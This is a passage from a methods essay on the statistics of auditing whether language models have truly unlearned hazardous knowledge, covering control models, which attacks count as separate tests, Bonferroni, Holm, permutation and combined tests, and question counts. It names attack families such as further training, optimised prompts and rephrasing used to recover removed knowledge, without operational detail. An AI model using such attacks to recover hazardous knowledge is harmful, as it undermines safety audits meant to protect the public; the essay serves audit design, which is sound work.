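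The three-sample test is a good way to stop harmless differences from causing a failure, but a poor basis for certifying removal. If the same idea were applied to a single score, with the original model at 65% and the control at 25%, an unlearned model at 44% would pass because it is closer to the control, although it has kept nearly half of the gap. In effect, the test has a margin of half the gap, which is far too generous for hazardous knowledge.

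An auditor can deal with harmless differences more directly by training several controls and measuring how much their scores vary. The earlier example compared 62 correct answers out of 200 with a control rate of exactly 25%, and gave a p-value of about 0.03. If the 25% is itself an estimate from 200 answers by one control, the p-value rises to about 0.09. If the true rates of harmless models also vary with a standard deviation of three points, it rises to about 0.17. (These figures treat the two sets of answers as independent. Comparing the models question by question would usually give a more precise result.)

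The simplest test is whether the unlearned model scores higher than every control. With 19 controls, a model that had perfectly unlearned the facts would score highest by chance one time in 20, which gives the usual 5% error rate. Dividing that rate by eight to correct for eight attacks would require 159 controls. Nobody will train that many large language models, so the auditor will have to train a few and assume a distribution for the control scores.

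### How much a successful attack proves

Kaur gives a general rule for all these cases: the evidence from an attack depends on how differently it performs on models with and without the knowledge. The earlier example from Kaur concerned attacks that fail. For an attack that succeeds, the relevant number is

success rate on models with the knowledge ÷ success rate on models without it

A high attack success rate is weak evidence on its own, because a model that never knew the facts might score nearly as high. With the earlier rates of 90% for a model that retains the knowledge and 10% for one without it, a successful attack multiplies the odds that the knowledge survived by nine. If the second rate is 85%, success multiplies the odds by only 1.06. If both rates are 90%, the auditor learns nothing from either success or failure.

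The rule also applies to single questions. Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace has a ratio close to one because almost any model would guess it. His parents' jobs have a very high ratio because hardly any model would guess a florist and a game developer. An audit with 50 hard-to-guess questions could easily be more informative than one with 200 easy-to-guess questions.

The auditor should choose the questions with one set of control runs and measure the baseline with another, before looking at the unlearned model's answers. Using a single run for both, by dropping every question the control answers correctly, makes the baseline falsely low. In the multiple-choice audit, a control that guesses gets about 50 of the 200 questions right. If those are dropped, its score on the remaining 150 is zero by construction. A perfectly unlearned model would still guess about 37 of the 150 correctly, and the auditor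 would mistake those guesses for a large recovery of the unlearned facts.

### When nobody can train a control

Since retraining usually costs too much, the auditor will often need a substitute for the control.

The developer can train the model on invented facts and then unlearn them. The model from before that training is a ready-made control, which is why Phi-1.5 was useful to Feng and colleagues. The facts shouldn't be guessable, so assigning them at random is better than writing plausible biographies. If each invented author's father gets one of 50 jobs at random, a model that never learned the facts will be right 2% of the time on average, whatever it infers from the name.

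Invented facts test the unlearning method but not the removal the client cares about. Success at removing invented authors is weak evidence that a method can remove biology knowledge, because a model may lose a few biographies learned in a short final round of training more easily than knowledge it picked up from thousands of documents. Ataee and Triantafillou found that most methods barely changed their measurements of the model's internals when removing TOFU's invented authors, but many changed them substantially when removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They suggest that undoing a brief round of training may legitimately require little change.

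A second option is to ask the unlearned model about matched facts that it can't have seen. If the forget set consists of phone numbers, the auditor could use numbers that a phone company assigned after the training data's cutoff date. The success rate on these numbers would include successes due to lucky guesses, clues and the judge's false alarms. The auditor also wouldn't need a second model. Attacks that involve further training should use examples that are as closely related to the matched facts as to the forget set.

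Matching the unseen questions to the forget set is hard. Newer numbers may follow different patterns, and newer scientific facts may be harder to guess than old ones. Unlearning may also have changed how the model answers questions about the forget set specifically. If it now refuses those questions but still guesses at the unseen ones, the baseline will be too high and could hide a leak.

The two options work best together. Before training, the developer could create 400 random facts of the same kind, add a randomly chosen 200 to the training data and withhold the rest. After the first 200 are unlearned, the auditor would attack both sets. Because the facts were assigned at random, any difference beyond sampling error must come from the training or the unlearning. This design can't be used on a model that has already been trained, and it still covers only invented facts.

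For hazardous biology in a finished model, there may be no good substitute for a model that never knew the facts. The facts are real and connected to ordinary science, so a model can work some of them out. In such cases, Kaur advises putting an upper bound on how often the attack succeeds without the knowledge. To claim recovery, the auditor should compare the model with the highest score that a control might plausibly reach. To claim absence, the auditor should compare it with the lowest plausible control score plus the margin.

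Suppose experts agree only that a control would score between 25% and 35% on the multiple-choice questions, and the margin is ten points. For a single attack, the auditor would need at least 82 correct answers out of 200 to claim recovery, up from 61 when the control's rate was exactly 25%. To claim absence, the auditor would need 58 or fewer, and would have to report anything from 59 to 81 as undecided.

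## Deciding which attacks, prompts, seeds and metrics are separate tests

An auditor who divides the 0.05 threshold by 96 treats each of the 96 results as a separate chance to declare the removal a failure. Correcting for 96 chances instead of eight raises the requirement from 67 correct answers to 72 and, as shown earlier, makes real recoveries much easier to miss. So the auditor needs a good reason for the number used in the correction.

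Lakens (2020) argues in *What's a family in family-wise error control?* that the number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. If a researcher will say "the treatment works" when any of three measures is significant, they are making one claim and have to correct for three tests. If they instead predict three specific effects, they are making three claims, each with its own 5% error rate, and readers can see how many failed. Lakens thinks people find families of tests confusing mainly because they state their claims vaguely.

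The claim in a recovery audit is usually that the removal failed, so a result belongs in the family if the auditor would make that claim based on that result alone. Most of the 96 results don't meet this condition.

### Attacks and prompts

The eight attacks are separate hypotheses because each is a different way to extract the knowledge and the client would act if any of them succeeded.

Different wordings of a prompt can be repetitions of one test or separate tests. Suppose a rephrasing attack asks each question in five wordings. If the auditor drew them at random from a list of 500 templates, the claim is about the whole list, so the auditor should average the five results. But if the auditor would report "asking in Spanish brings the knowledge back", Spanish is a separate hypothesis. Averaging would also hide such a leak, since a ten-point recovery in one wording out of five raises the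 average by only two points. Wordings that the auditor expects to give different results, such as translations or role-play, should therefore be separate attacks.

The auditor could also count a question as recovered if any of the five wordings elicits the answer. This is a single test, provided the control gets the same five chances.

Some attacks are conversations in which each prompt depends on the previous answer. Kaur treats a whole campaign of such prompts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred of them. Another trial has to start again with a different operator or seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these statistics in their own favour by counting each prompt separately, because a hundred failed prompts look like a hundred pieces of evidence that the model is safe.

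### Metrics

The letter and text metrics both measure whether the model can recognise the right answer among four options, while the other two measure whether it can produce the answer unaided. Feng and colleagues' biology model scored much higher on the letter metric than on its written answers because these are different abilities.

Within each pair, the metrics are alternative measures of the same thing, so the auditor needs only one test. *Multiplicity Control, School Uniforms, and other Perplexing Debates* (Cribbie, 2017) lists the usual ways to reduce several outcomes to one test, which include naming one primary outcome or combining several into a composite. Naming one is better here, because averaging all four metrics would turn a ten-point recovery on the letter metric alone into 2.5 points. The FDA raises a related concern that composites can mislead when a drug mostly affects their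 least important component.

If the client cares only about what users can get the model to write, the written answer is the primary metric and the family has eight tests. If recognising the answer would also count as failure, the family has 16. Going from eight tests to 16 raises the number of correct answers required on the multiple-choice questions only from 67 to 68, so an auditor who is unsure should include both outcomes.

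The auditor can still publish the two remaining metrics as exploratory results. The FDA doesn't require a correction for exploratory endpoints, because companies generally don't use them to support conclusions, so the auditor can't later cite either metric as proof that the removal failed.

### Questions and repeated runs

Each of the 200 questions supplies one observation to each test, so the questions don't add to the number of tests. This follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats an eval's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions.

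The three seeds repeat the same attack, so the auditor should average each question's three scores and analyse the 200 averages. Treating the 600 answers as if they came from 600 questions is a mistake, because three answers to the same question are not independent. In the extreme case where the model gives the same answer every time, pooling would raise the chance of wrongly finding recovery in a model that is only guessing from 5% to about 15%.

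Repeated answers to the same question do add some information. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly across questions from zero to one. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. By the same formula, 200 questions with three answers each give about the same precision as 360 questions with one answer each.

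This works when the seed affects each answer separately, as in repeated sampling. When an attack trains the model further, one seed affects all 200 answers, so a lucky run can raise the whole score. Averaging still gives the right estimate, but its uncertainty must include the variation between runs, and three runs are too few to estimate that variation well. If their scores have a standard deviation of three points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 1.6 and 19 points. For these attacks, running more seeds would probably be a better use of the auditor's time than adding more metrics.

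Averaging also assumes that the auditor wants to know how well a typical run works. A determined attacker might restart the training several times and keep the best result. The auditor can still test for this as one hypothesis by defining "three restarts, keep the best" as the attack and giving the control three restarts too.

### Seeds that produce different models

The seeds discussed so far belong to the attack. Training and unlearning also use seeds, and changing either seed produces a different model.

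The researchers behind *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* measured how much each matters for image classifiers. They trained each classifier with 75 different seeds, then unlearned a class of images from every trained model ten times, with a different unlearning seed each time. With I training seeds and J unlearning seeds per trained model, the uncertainty of the average score is:

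variance of the average = (training variance + unlearning variance ÷ J) ÷ I

Increasing J, the number of unlearning runs per trained model, reduces only the variance that comes from unlearning. For example, the unlearning method UNSIR had a training variance of about 39 and an unlearning variance of about 23 for accuracy on the forgotten class, so a single run has a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Averaging over ten unlearning seeds on one trained model reduces this to 6.4, while averaging over ten training seeds with one unlearning run each reduces it to 2.5. Some methods always produce the same result from the same trained model, so repeating them on that model adds no information. One such method's score still had a standard deviation of about 21 points across training seeds.

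Unlearning seeds sometimes matter more than training seeds. When the researchers removed a subclass instead of a whole class, the Random Labels method had an unlearning variance of 43 and a training variance of 7.

The number of seeds required therefore depends heavily on the method. To get a 95% confidence interval two points wide for accuracy on a whole forgotten class, UNSIR would need about 184 training seeds with three unlearning seeds each. Bad Teacher would need 12 training seeds with four unlearning seeds each, and Random Labels would need one with two. The researchers recommend more unlearning runs per model when training takes a lot of compute. If training seeds and unlearning seeds contribute equal variance, and training takes 100 times as much compute as unlearning and testing, ten unlearning runs per model is best.

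They also trained a small Llama language model on TOFU's invented authors with five seeds, and for some unlearning methods the results covered nearly the whole possible range. Part of that spread is expected, because one of the two scores was a p-value from a comparison with a never-trained control, and p-values range widely even when two models behave identically. Each training run took about ten minutes because it only added the invented authors to an existing model. Running the same experiment on facts scattered through a large model's original training data would take too much compute to be practical.

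An auditor needs several training seeds to test a developer's claim that an unlearning method works. If the developer claims instead that one released model has lost the knowledge, the auditor should test that model, since the scores of models trained with other seeds are irrelevant to that claim.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, give an example. They tested whether forgotten facts return when a model's weights are stored with only four bits each, which saves memory. They unlearned the same facts with three seeds, using a method called SalUn, and set a limit of 5% accuracy on the forget set. The three models scored 4.4%, 5.5% and 5.6%, so one passed. The average of 5.2% says something about SalUn, but a company would release only one of the three. (A developer might be tempted to release the lucky one, which is a problem of selection.)

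### Questions about the same person

Suppose the 200 questions cover 20 people, with ten questions each. If a model retains a trace of one person, it will probably do better on several of that person's questions. Clues work the same way. A surname like Al-Kuwaiti hints at a birthplace, a nationality and a first language. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and the **design effect** measures how much they inflate the variance:

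design effect = 1 + (questions per cluster − 1) × correlation within a cluster

With ten questions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The **effective sample size** is therefore 200 ÷ 1.9, or about 105 independent questions. This clustering raises the p-value for the earlier result of 62 correct answers from 0.03 to roughly 0.08. An auditor who ignored the clusters and kept the threshold of 61 would find recovery in about 11% of perfect removals.

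Correlation between related questions can increase the standard error even more in real tests. When Miller accounted for questions that shared a passage in DROP, a reading test, the standard error for Anthropic models tripled. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. Because the increase varies so much between tests, the auditor should estimate the correlation from the data instead of assuming it.

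Clustering matters even more when no attack recovers anything. With 200 independent questions and no recoveries, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.5%. If the model leaks either everything about a person or nothing, the audit has only 20 independent observations, and the bound is 14%. Most cases lie between these two. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for an exact bound, because the effective sample size is only an approximation based on variance, and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

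Twenty clusters are also too few for the usual corrections. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% error rate has one of 8% to 12%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, accounts for clusters by resampling whole groups of questions, which is also unreliable with so few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating intervals in simulations of small tests with clustered questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters explicitly gave intervals that contained the true score as often as they should across sample sizes.

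The problem is easier to avoid when writing the questions. With the same correlation, two questions about each of 100 people would give about as much information as 182 independent questions.

The auditor must also state the unit being counted. Kaur describes a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but reported only how many prompts had produced a harmful one, so nobody outside the company can calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users. In an unlearning audit, "2% of questions leaked" likewise means something different from "2% of answers leaked."

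### Hard cases

Suppose one attack trains the model further, and the auditor tries it with ten learning rates. Averaging the results makes little sense, because an attacker would use whichever rate works best. But counting a success at any rate raises the chance of a false positive, as the FDA warns about drug trials that test several doses. The auditor can count each rate as a separate test. With the seven other attacks, that makes 17 tests, and each then needs 68 correct answers out of 200 to count as a success. Alternatively, the auditor can choose a rate using separate practice questions and run only that one on the 200 test questions. The search for the best rate is then part of the attack, so the control should get its own search.

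**Abandoned pilot runs.** If an auditor tries twelve attacks on the real questions, drops four that recover nothing and reports eight, the family still has twelve tests, because the auditor would have reported any of the four if it had succeeded. *evalci* likewise corrects for every comparison it runs, not just those the user might want to report. A run that crashed before producing scores doesn't count, and neither does a pilot on separate practice questions.

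Sometimes the auditor has no record of what was tried. Frane (2020) notes in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* that without planned tests, there may be no meaningful number of tests to correct for. The best remedy is to take the attack that seemed to work and test it once on fresh questions.

Two auditors who test a model for different clients can each keep a 5% error rate. Lane describes a similar case in *Multiple Comparisons (3 of 3)*, where one researcher compares when baby boys and girls start to crawl, and a colleague uses the same data to compare babies born in winter and summer. Lane sees a strong argument that neither should have to correct for the other's comparison. But if a regulator will reject the model when either auditor finds recovery, a false positive in either audit causes a wrong rejection. If the audits are independent, a model that has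 fully unlearned the material will be rejected 9.75% of the time. The regulator could keep this rate to at most 5% by asking each auditor to test at 2.5%.

**A re-audit after a fix** starts a new family of tests, because the repaired model is a new model. The auditor should rerun all eight attacks, since the developer may have blocked only the one that worked. The questions should be new, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

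Repeated audits also create a problem for absence claims. The model must pass every attack within an audit, but a developer who can resubmit it needs to pass only one audit. Suppose the developer's fixes between audits change nothing, and the model's leakage under one attack is exactly at the margin. Each audit could then wrongly pass the model up to 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one false pass in ten independent audits could reach 40%. One solution is to allow an error rate of 2.5% in the first audit, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous rate in each later audit, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

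### Broad or narrow families

Some researchers think that families should be as small as possible, or that nobody should correct at all. Cribbie reports their best argument: six tests in one study have the same purpose as six studies with one test each, so a correction seems to penalize the more thorough researcher. In an audit, an attack that succeeds on its own might no longer count because the auditor also tried seven others. *On the sensible application of familywise alpha adjustment* is less extreme and recommends correcting only when a researcher wants to claim that a specific collection of tests contains no false positives.

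An audit that can fail a developer on any one of eight results comes close to making that claim. The comparison with six separate studies is also weaker here, because the audit leads to a single conclusion and separate studies usually each lead to their own.

Critics also object that any choice of which tests to correct for together is arbitrary. An auditor who corrects for eight attacks could also correct for every test in their career, or every test in a journal's history. Frane replies that treating each test in isolation is just as extreme, and that readers usually want to know about one investigation. He concedes that the choice is partly subjective, but so are the sample size and the smallest effect worth detecting, and researchers can give good reasons for those. The family should contain the tests that inform the same decision. If an audit will determine whether one model is released,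 the family includes the tests used for that decision and excludes those run for last year's client.

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, propose basing the correction on what the tests cost instead. If extra tests are free, a researcher can profit from false positives by running many tests, and a full correction removes that incentive. If costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, they see no need for a correction. For drug trials, which fall in between, their formula lowers a 5% threshold for a single test to 3.2% each for two tests and 2.6% each for three, and never goes below 1.4%. If costs kept rising in the same way, eight tests would get about 1.9% each, three times the 0.6% from dividing 5% by eight.

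This is a good argument for being stricter about easy rewordings than about laborious training runs. But the model behind it is meant to give researchers the right incentives, and it allows some errors to encourage research. A developer whose sound AI model fails an audit is no better off because the attack took a lot of effort. The decision at stake is therefore a better guide to how strict an audit should be than the effort an attack takes.

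Developers and auditors also have reasons to add tests to the family or leave them out. A developer facing a recovery audit could ask for dozens of weak extra attacks, which would make the correction stricter. An auditor eager to find a failure could leave out attacks that recovered nothing. In an absence audit, the developer would prefer a short list, because the model has to pass every test on it. The parties should therefore agree on the family, with a reason for each attack, before anyone sees a result.

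## Limiting the chance of even one false recovery finding

Once the auditor has settled on a family of eight attacks, the next choice is which error to limit. The family-wise error rate is the right one when a single recovery finding is enough to fail the model or bring a fine, because one false positive then costs the developer as much as eight would. (An absence claim needs no such correction, since the model has to pass every test.)

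*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) treats each inspection of a company's unlearning as a hypothesis test and lets the auditor choose how many independent inspections to run. It gives a lower bound on the chance that one inspection misses data the company failed to delete, which is a reason to inspect more often. But if a single accusation is enough for a penalty, ten inspections that each have a 5% chance of falsely accusing an honest company would penalise about 40% of honest companies.

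*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, tests many combinations of unlearning method and underlying system, and no single result determines the conclusions about the others. It therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of findings that are false and is more lenient than limiting the chance of even one false finding.

### Bonferroni and Holm

Suppose the eight attacks in the hypothetical audit produce these p-values:

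| Attack | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training A | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.008 |
| Optimised prompt A | 0.0068 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.048 |
| Further training B | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.072 |
| Repeated sampling A | 0.013 | 0.00625 | 0.01 | 0.072 |
| Rephrasing A | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.12 |
| Optimised prompt B | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.0167 | 0.135 |
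| Repeated sampling B | 0.21 | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 0.42 |
| Rephrasing B | 0.62 | 0.00625 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Six attacks would pass the uncorrected threshold of 0.05.

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the 5% equally among the eight tests, so an attack counts as successful only if its p-value is at most 0.00625. Only further training A meets this threshold. An attack that recovers nothing has at most a 0.625% chance of a p-value that low. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of even one false recovery finding is at most 8 × 0.625% = 5%, however strongly the attacks are correlated.

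The bound is loose if some attacks really work, because those attacks can't produce false positives. **Holm's procedure** makes use of this slack:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/7, the one after that with 0.05/6, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and treat it and all larger ones as not significant.

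Further training A passes as before. Optimised prompt A has a p-value of 0.0068, which is too high for Bonferroni but below 0.05/7, or about 0.0071. Further training B has a p-value of 0.012, which is above 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, so it fails and the procedure stops with two findings.

Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold after each success, but still keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%. Suppose that k of the eight attacks truly recover nothing, and consider the first time the procedure wrongly counts one of them as a success. Every earlier success was real, so all k useless attacks were still in the list, and the threshold was at most 0.05/k. A false finding therefore requires at least one of the k useless attacks to have a p-value of 0.05/k or less. By the same sum as before, the chance of that is at most k × 0.05/k = 5%.

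Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, show that the same reasoning covers a wide range of step-by-step procedures that meet two conditions. First, the threshold for a remaining test must never become stricter as more tests succeed. Second, the error rate must stay below 5% in one case, when the auditor has already found every attack that works and no others.

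Holm never flags fewer attacks than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for a list like this. If a single finding is enough to fail the model, both procedures give the same verdict, because they use the same threshold for the smallest p-value. But with Holm, the developer also learns about a second leak to fix.

The last column of the table gives adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. The auditor multiplies each p-value by the number of tests left at that step and, if the result is lower than the previous adjusted value, uses the previous value instead. Multiplication gives 0.065 for repeated sampling A, so the auditor raises it to 0.072, the value in the row above. Tests can therefore have the same adjusted p-value even when the evidence isn't equally strong. *evalci* applied Holm to 36 comparisons between models, and three pairs ended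 up with the same adjusted value of 0.065 for this reason.

When hypotheses are logically linked, the correction can be relaxed further. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* compares a model at three stages: before fine-tuning, after it and after unlearning. It first tests whether the stages differ at all, and if they do, it compares them in pairs with a Bonferroni correction. That correction is stricter than necessary because, if the three stages are not all the same, at most one pair can be the same. Only one of the three comparisons can then produce a false positive, so each could use the full 5%. The eight attacks have no such links, since any combination of them could work or fail.

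### Shuffling the labels

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst case, in which false positives from different attacks never coincide. They will often coincide in the hypothetical audit, because all eight attacks use the same 200 questions. Assuming the attacks are independent only raises the threshold from 0.00625 to 0.0064. Westfall and Young's permutation test gains more power by using the correlation between the attacks' results.

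The test relies on a simple fact, which *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* uses for brain scans with a very large number of tests. A family contains at least one false positive exactly when the largest statistic among the true null hypotheses crosses the threshold. The auditor therefore needs to know how large the largest of the eight statistics tends to get when no attack works, and can find out by shuffling:

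1. For each attack, calculate the unlearned model's average lead over the control across the 200 questions, and divide it by its standard error.
2. Toss a coin for each question. On heads, swap the labels "unlearned" and "control" on that question's scores, for all eight attacks at once.
3. Recompute the eight statistics and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 another 9,998 times, which gives 9,999 shuffles.
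5. For each attack, count the shuffles whose largest statistic was at least as high as the attack's real one. Add one to the count for the real data, and divide by 10,000. The result is the attack's corrected p-value.

Swapping all eight attacks together preserves their correlation. If a question is easy for one model under most attacks, it stays that way in every shuffle. Results from the three seeds must also be swapped together, as they are if the auditor has averaged them. *K-Bench* instead pools 200 queries under each of three seeds into 600 paired observations, which overstates the evidence if the queries are the same for every seed.

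As with Holm, the auditor can set aside the attacks that pass and repeat the test on the rest. The next table shows the results this would give for the eight p-values, assuming normally distributed statistics and the same correlation between every pair of attacks.

| Correlation between attacks | First threshold for each attack | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0064 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0086 | 2 |
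| 0.8 | 0.015 | 4 |

As the correlation approaches one, the eight tests become a single test and the threshold returns to 0.05. The auditor doesn't have to estimate the correlation, because the shuffles reproduce it.

*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) shows that, under the paper's assumptions, the permutation threshold approaches the best single threshold an analyst could choose if they knew exactly how the tests depend on one another and which null hypotheses are true.

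Westfall-Young can have little practical advantage over Holm. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulated pairwise comparisons of three to 20 conditions, such as different models or prompts, on shared test items. For yes-or-no scores on 200 items, the actual family-wise error rate was 3.1% with Holm and 4.6% with Westfall-Young, so Holm left more of the permitted 5% unused. But averaged over all sample sizes, the chance of showing that the best condition beat every other was 21.9% with Holm and only 22.9% with Westfall-Young. With 50 items, Westfall-Young's error rate was 6.9%, above the target. The paper recommends a related resampling method, Romano-Wolf, for 30 items or more, unless any condition has fewer than five "yes" or fewer than five "no" scores. An audit that recovers almost no phone numbers would often fall under that exception, and Holm is the safer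 choice there.

### When the swap is valid

Swapping is valid if the labels carry no information when an attack recovers nothing. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) states the null hypothesis as independence between the scores and the systems' labels. This is a stronger condition than two models having the same average. For example, a control that guesses on every question and an unlearned model that refuses half of them and does better on the rest could both score 25%, yet their answers would look quite different.

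The FDA warns that resampling can produce too many false positives when the data have a different shape in the two groups. Dividing by the standard error in step 1 reduces this problem in large samples. It doesn't help if the audit treats the models differently, for instance by giving the unlearned model more attempts per question.

Goeman and Solari give the exact condition for the whole family: the swap must leave unchanged the joint distribution of the statistics for all attacks that recover nothing. The same set of swaps must also be valid for every attack. If it is, the error rate stays within 5% at any sample size. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), which audits the confidence that language models express, likewise recommends exact or sign-flip tests for small audits where the null hypothesis allows them. (Flipping the sign of a question's score difference is the same as swapping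 its two labels.)

The auditor should randomize related questions as a group. If the 200 questions cover 20 people, that means tossing one coin per person. *PerfArena* (2026), a ranking of language models by the speed of the code they write, resamples whole programming problems for its pairwise tests, because solutions to the same problem in different programming languages are correlated. One of its two competitions has only ten problems, so these tests have little power there.

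Even when the swap is valid, the auditor learns only that these two models differ on questions of this kind. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) compares permutation tests that swap scores by system, by input or by both, and notes that each choice involves its own assumptions about where the data came from. Swapping within questions treats the questions as a random sample and the two models as fixed. Suppose a lucky training seed made the unlearned model four points better at multiple-choice questions in general. With enough questions, the test would find "recovery" under several attacks even though the model had lost every fact in the forget set. A lucky run of an attack that trains the model further creates the same problem.

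To allow for such differences, the auditor would have to shuffle whole models. With one unlearned model and one control, there are only two arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5. With 19 controls, it can reach 0.05. If the auditor uses the largest statistic, those 19 are enough for all eight attacks, which would otherwise take the 159 controls mentioned earlier. The auditor runs all eight attacks on all 20 models, puts the scores for each attack on a common scale, keeps each model's largest score and checks whether the unlearned model's is the highest.

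### Showing that something leaks without showing how

If the model fails the audit when any attack recovers something, the auditor may not need to know which attack succeeded. It's enough to reject the **overall null hypothesis** that none of the eight attacks recovers anything.

**Fisher's test** combines the evidence from all the attacks by adding up the logarithms of the p-values:

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₈)

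If no attack works and the tests are independent, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with 16 degrees of freedom and exceeds 26.3 only 5% of the time. The eight p-values give 58.6, for a combined p-value of about one in a million.

That figure greatly overstates the evidence when attacks share questions. If all eight tests were copies of one another, Fisher's test would find recovery in 19% of perfect removals instead of 5%. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* examined the same problem with correlated genetic variants. Fisher's method kept its error rate under control on average when the researchers used it with an empirical null distribution. The auditor can build this distribution from the same coin tosses as before by computing Fisher's sum, instead of the largest statistic, in each shuffle.

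**Simes's test** sorts the p-values and rejects the overall null hypothesis if the smallest is at most 0.05 × 1/8, or the second smallest is at most 0.05 × 2/8, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. It is valid for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation. In the hypothetical audit it adds nothing to Bonferroni, because further training A's p-value is already below the lowest threshold. If that p-value had been 0.0066, Bonferroni and Holm would have rejected nothing, but Simes would still have rejected the overall null hypothesis, because the second smallest p-value, 0.0068, is below 0.0125.

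Fisher's test is best at detecting several modest leaks, while the largest-statistic test is best at detecting one big leak among seven failures. The auditor has to choose between them in advance, since running both and reporting the better result creates another multiple-testing problem.

An overall test is a sound basis for failing a model, but it doesn't show the developer what to repair. **Closed testing** can turn overall tests into findings about particular attacks. To attribute recovery to further training A, the auditor must reject the overall null hypothesis for every group of attacks that contains it, from that attack alone to all eight together. There are 128 such groups, which a computer can easily check. If the auditor uses Bonferroni within each group, the result is Holm's procedure.

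### Favouring the strongest attacks

So far every attack has had the same share of the 5%. An auditor who expects some attacks to be stronger can give them larger shares, provided the shares add up to 5% and the auditor sets them before seeing any results. The Bonferroni proof still holds, because it depends only on the sum of the shares. Holm's method also has a weighted version, which splits the whole 5% among the attacks still in the list in proportion to their original shares.

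Suppose the auditor expects the two further training attacks to work best and gives them 1.5% each, leaving a third of a percent for each of the other six. Further training A and B both pass, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.012. The remaining six attacks then share the 5% equally, and optimised prompt A passes at the new threshold of 0.0083. That makes three findings, one more than with equal shares. If the auditor had instead given the larger shares to rephrasing B and repeated sampling B, only further training A would have passed.

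In **fixed-order testing**, the auditor lists the attacks in advance and tests each in order at the full 5% level, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. The first attack on the list that truly recovers nothing has at most a 5% chance of giving a significant result. If it doesn't give one, testing ends, so the chance of even one false finding is at most 5%.

If the attacks are tested in the order further training A, further training B, optimised prompt A, optimised prompt B, repeated sampling A, repeated sampling B, the first five pass and the sixth stops the test. If rephrasing B came first, its p-value of 0.62 would end the audit with no findings. The FDA gives a similar example of a trial whose first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and whose second has a p-value of 0.001. The second doesn't count, although it would have passed under Bonferroni.

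This makes fixed-order testing a poor way to decide whether a model fails, because the verdict depends entirely on the first attack. It works better when the tests have a natural order. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) remove uncertain parts of AI-written programs until the rest can probably be completed into a correct program. They test a range of settings for how much uncertainty to keep, and offer fixed-order testing as an alternative to Bonferroni and Holm.

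When an unlearning audit runs one attack at several strengths, the tests have a natural order. The auditor could train the model on 500 examples, then 100, then 20, then five, and stop when recovery is no longer significant. Each test uses the full 5% significance level, and the client learns how little training brings the knowledge back.

### The cost in questions

A stricter threshold requires more data to detect the same leak. The table gives the approximate number of questions needed to detect one attack's leak 80% of the time when the control's rate is exactly 25%.

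| Correction | Threshold | Leak of 5 points | Leak of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attack | 0.05 | 480 | 125 |
| Largest statistic, eight attacks with correlation 0.8 | 0.015 | 700 | 180 |
| Bonferroni, eight attacks | 0.00625 | 860 | 220 |
| Bonferroni, all 96 results | 0.00052 | 1,300 | 330 |

Correcting for eight attacks raises the number of questions needed by nearly 80%, and correcting for all 96 results requires about 50% more questions than correcting for eight attacks. Halving the size of the leak that the audit must detect roughly quadruples the number, so this size matters more than the choice of correction. If the control's rate is also estimated from the same number of questions, the figures roughly double, though comparing the models question by question can reduce that increase.

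*Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* finds that the Bonferroni correction may reduce power only slightly in studies with tens of thousands of people but becomes too conservative in small ones, such as studies of rare diseases. An auditor can usually increase the sample size more easily than a researcher studying a rare disease, because writing another 200 questions often takes little work. But a small forget set limits how many independent questions the auditor can write. If the developer removed 40 facts about one person, rewording each fact 20 times won't produce 800 independent questions.

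### Should a safety audit accept more false alarms?

Missing a real leak of bioweapons knowledge could be far worse than delaying the release of a safe model. On this view, an auditor who corrects for eight attacks protects the developer but increases the risk to the public. With 200 questions, as shown earlier, the correction lowers the chance of detecting a ten-point leak from 92% to 70%.

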